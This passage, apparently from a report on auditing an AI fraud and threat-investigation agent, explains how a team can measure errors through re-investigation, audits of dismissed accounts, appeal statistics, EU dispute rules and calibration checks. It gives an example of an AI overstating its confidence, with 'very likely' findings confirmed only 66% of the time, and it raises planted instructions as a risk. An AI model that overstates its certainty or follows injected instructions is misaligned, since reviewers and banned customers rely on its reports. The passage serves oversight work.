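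### Blind re-investigation of a random sample

Seeded errors can't reveal mistakes that nobody imagined. To find those, the team can choose completed findings at random and have a second investigator redo them from the raw records, without seeing the AI's summary or the first reviewer's decision. The second investigator also has to run new searches.

The sample should include both approved and rejected findings. Suppose the team re-investigates 50 reviewed findings over six months and concludes that the AI was wrong about 30 of them. If the first reviewers had rejected 21 of those 30, they caught 70% of the errors, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 83%. A sample of only approved findings would include the nine errors the reviewers missed but not the 21 they caught, so the team couldn't calculate this rate.

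The second investigator can be wrong too. When the two verdicts differ, a third person should compare the records without knowing which verdict came first. Anthropic's CLUE team tracks disagreements with the tool's labels, but a disagreement can be counted as an error only after someone establishes who was right. Some cases will remain unclear, and the team should report them separately instead of counting them as correct.

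The team should also draw the sample by computer before anyone looks at the cases. If managers choose the cases, they may pick the interesting ones, and the sample won't represent the whole queue. Two re-investigations a week at two hours each, together with the five seeded errors, would take half of the team's ten audit hours.

### Auditing dismissals

The other five hours would allow 25 twelve-minute checks of dismissed accounts. These checks matter because an agent may dismiss an account only because it didn't find enough evidence. According to Willner, for example, Google's agent labels an alert a "False Positive" when it finds no substantial evidence to support further review.

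An audit that turns up nothing is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true share of missed offenders is m, the chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 60 clean cases, the miss rate could still be nearly 5%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 clean cases, which would take more than two years at 25 a week. Even a 0.1% miss rate would mean 99 missed offenders among each week's dismissals, about four times the 25 in the earlier example.

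These sums assume that the auditor recognises every offender. An auditor who catches only 60% of them could find none in 60 cases even if the true rate were about 8%. Auditors are looking for very rare targets, so the team should plant some known offenders among the dismissals as well.

The team will find more misses if it directs more of its checks to borderline cases. Suppose the AI gives every account a suspicion score, 2,000 dismissed accounts a week score just below the threshold for a flag, and 20 of the 25 missed offenders are among them. One in 100 checks of these borderline accounts would then find an offender, compared with about one in 19,000 checks of the other dismissed accounts.

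If the team spends 20 of its 25 weekly checks on borderline accounts and five on the rest, after 40 weeks it might have found eight offenders in 800 borderline cases and none in 200 others. It has to weight each group by its size:

missed offenders a week = (2,000 × 8/800) + (96,530 × 0/200) = 20

If the team wrongly treated all 1,000 checks as one random sample, it would estimate 788 missed offenders a week. Even though the 200 checks in the second group found no missed offenders, there could still be more than 1,400 a week among the other 96,530 accounts. Sampling borderline cases is a good way to find missed offenders, but some checks have to remain random, as with the short checks of flagged accounts.

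### Appeals and what few reversals mean

Appeals add evidence that the team's own audits may lack, because customers know things the logs don't contain. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives those for late 2024. For late 2025, Anthropic reported the bans, and the campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces the company's appeal figures.

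| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic doesn't explain why. It may have made more mistakes, become better at recognising them or banned different kinds of users. The totals include bans for using Claude from unsupported countries and for breaking the terms of service, so they don't measure its threat investigations.

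Anthropic overturned only 0.4% of its bans in the first half of 2026, but 96.5% of banned accounts never appealed. If none of the unappealed bans was wrong, the 42,000 reversals might be nearly all the mistakes. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number could be even higher if Anthropic rejected many valid appeals.

The number of reversals depends on three things besides the number of bans:

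reversals = bans × share that are wrong × share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts and 300 of the bans are wrong. If 5% of the wrongly banned users appeal and the company recognises its mistake in 40% of those cases, it overturns six bans. A company that made only six mistakes and corrected them all on appeal would also report six overturned bans.

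Bans that nobody contested may well be sounder than the rest, because innocent customers probably have more reason to appeal than scammers, who can often open another account. But some innocent people give up or can't use the appeal route. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, which could be difficult for someone whose account a thief has taken over. A rejected appeal doesn't prove that a ban was right either. In *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, rvarella asked about reports that appeals were failing without explanation, and a reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts.

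Reversal rates elsewhere are much higher. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Most of these platforms do different work from an AI company, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic rejects too many appeals.

### What EU law requires

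The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets users challenge a platform's decision through the platform itself, an independent dispute body or a court. Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that Article 17 requires platforms to tell affected users about these options. Under Article 20, platforms can't decide internal appeals by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Under Article 21, certified dispute bodies review cases, usually for free to the user. Their decisions don't bind the platform, but it must cooperate in good faith. Article 24 requires platforms to publish the number of these disputes, their outcomes, the median time they took and how many of the dispute bodies' decisions the platform carried out.

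The law does not cover everything an AI company offers. Anthropic reports under it only for certain features of Claude.ai. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, its developer forum and the first version of its video generator, Sora. OpenAI publishes its complaint figures in separate data files. The largest services have additional duties. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in April that the Commission was still assessing whether ChatGPT Search should be classified as one of these services.

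Independent reviewers can check a platform's decision only if the platform hands over the evidence. In the year to March 2026, the dispute body Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Platforms supplied the content needed to judge fewer than 150 of them, and the centre overturned 35% of those suspensions. When a platform sends nothing, the centre decides in the user's favour by default, which doesn't establish that the user was innocent. Across all its disputes, the centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review, or 88% if default decisions are included.

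Outside review also misses some of the cases that worry threat investigators most. Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes over hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, which would exclude many of the people who complained about Meta. A company that wants an independent check of those bans has to arrange it itself. It should also keep the records behind every ban, since platforms sometimes told the centre that they could not find the disputed content.

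### Calibration and the missing evidence

The same measurements can test the AI's stated likelihoods. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the findings it rates 80% likely turn out to be true. Suppose the team re-investigates 50 findings that the AI rated "very likely" (80–95%) and confirms only 33. That is 66%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 78%. The whole interval is below 80%, so the AI is overconfident and the team should stop using "very likely" as a reason to shorten a check.

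Published work on fraud investigation rarely tests whether human review catches errors. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None reported calibration, time per decision or dollar cost per decision, including one of the most detailed, which evaluated 500 credit-card fraud investigations. Only three sources included evidence from human reviewers or users. Gabani also searched for research on the design or results of appeals against AI-assisted moderation and found none.

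The survey had a single author, whose main search ended in May 2026. A later spot check found some newer work that does measure calibration, and Tsegai and colleagues published time and cost figures for AIDA, their alert investigator. Companies may also keep some measurements private to avoid helping offenders. But a customer who wants to know whether a vendor's "90% confidence" is accurate will usually have to test it.

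Gabani proposes five questions as a minimum before anyone relies on such a system:

- How quickly must it decide, and how many cases will go to the language model?
- What does each decision cost, and is the improvement worth it?
- Which results trigger automatic action, which go to a person, and which lead to nothing?
- Do the records support its explanations, and would tests reveal invented ones?
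- What happens when an attacker plants instructions or false evidence in the material it reads?

Calibration belongs with the third question, because a 90% threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it. Gabani recommends reporting reviewers' accuracy, workload and over-reliance separately, along with the outcomes for users. The four measures in this section provide much of this information.

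### When to slow down, retrain or reopen cases

The team should decide what each result will lead to before it sees any results, because it will be tempting to explain away a bad one when the queue is full. The following thresholds are invented, and a company would set its own according to the harm its mistakes can do:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the catch rate on seeded errors is below 80% | Reduce the number of findings the AI may submit |
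| Re-investigation finds that the AI's error rate has clearly risen | Stop automatic bans and return to the previous model or instructions |
| Reviewers miss most seeded errors of one kind | Train all reviewers on that kind and change the form |
| An audit finds a missed offender | Search past dismissals for the same pattern |
| An appeal or re-investigation reveals a wrong ban | Reopen every case that depended on the same mistake |
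| A public attribution or referral proves wrong | Correct it at once, and pause others based on similar evidence |

If the review catches 24 of 40 seeded errors, the upper end of the interval is 74%, so the first rule applies. If it catches 30, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%, and the team would keep measuring. The team can apply the last three rules without statistics because one serious mistake is enough reason to look for others.

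A low catch rate can come from too little time or from not knowing what to look for. To find out which, the team could give reviewers 12 minutes for half of the seeded errors and 24 minutes for the other half, mixing in ordinary findings at both time limits so that the longer time doesn't reveal which findings are tests. If reviewers catch many more errors with 24 minutes, the AI should submit fewer findings so that each gets more time. If the extra time makes little difference, training or a better display of the evidence is more likely to help. The team needs new seeded errors after the training because reviewers may remember the old ones.

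Before reopening cases, the team has to work out what caused the mistake. For account 2086, it was a search that covered only seven days of messages. The team could use the logs of past investigations to find other bans that relied on the same narrow search. Software could rerun those searches over 90 days, and reviewers would read only the cases with new results, starting with any that the company had referred to the police. If the new records clear a customer, the company should restore the account and explain the mistake without waiting for an appeal.
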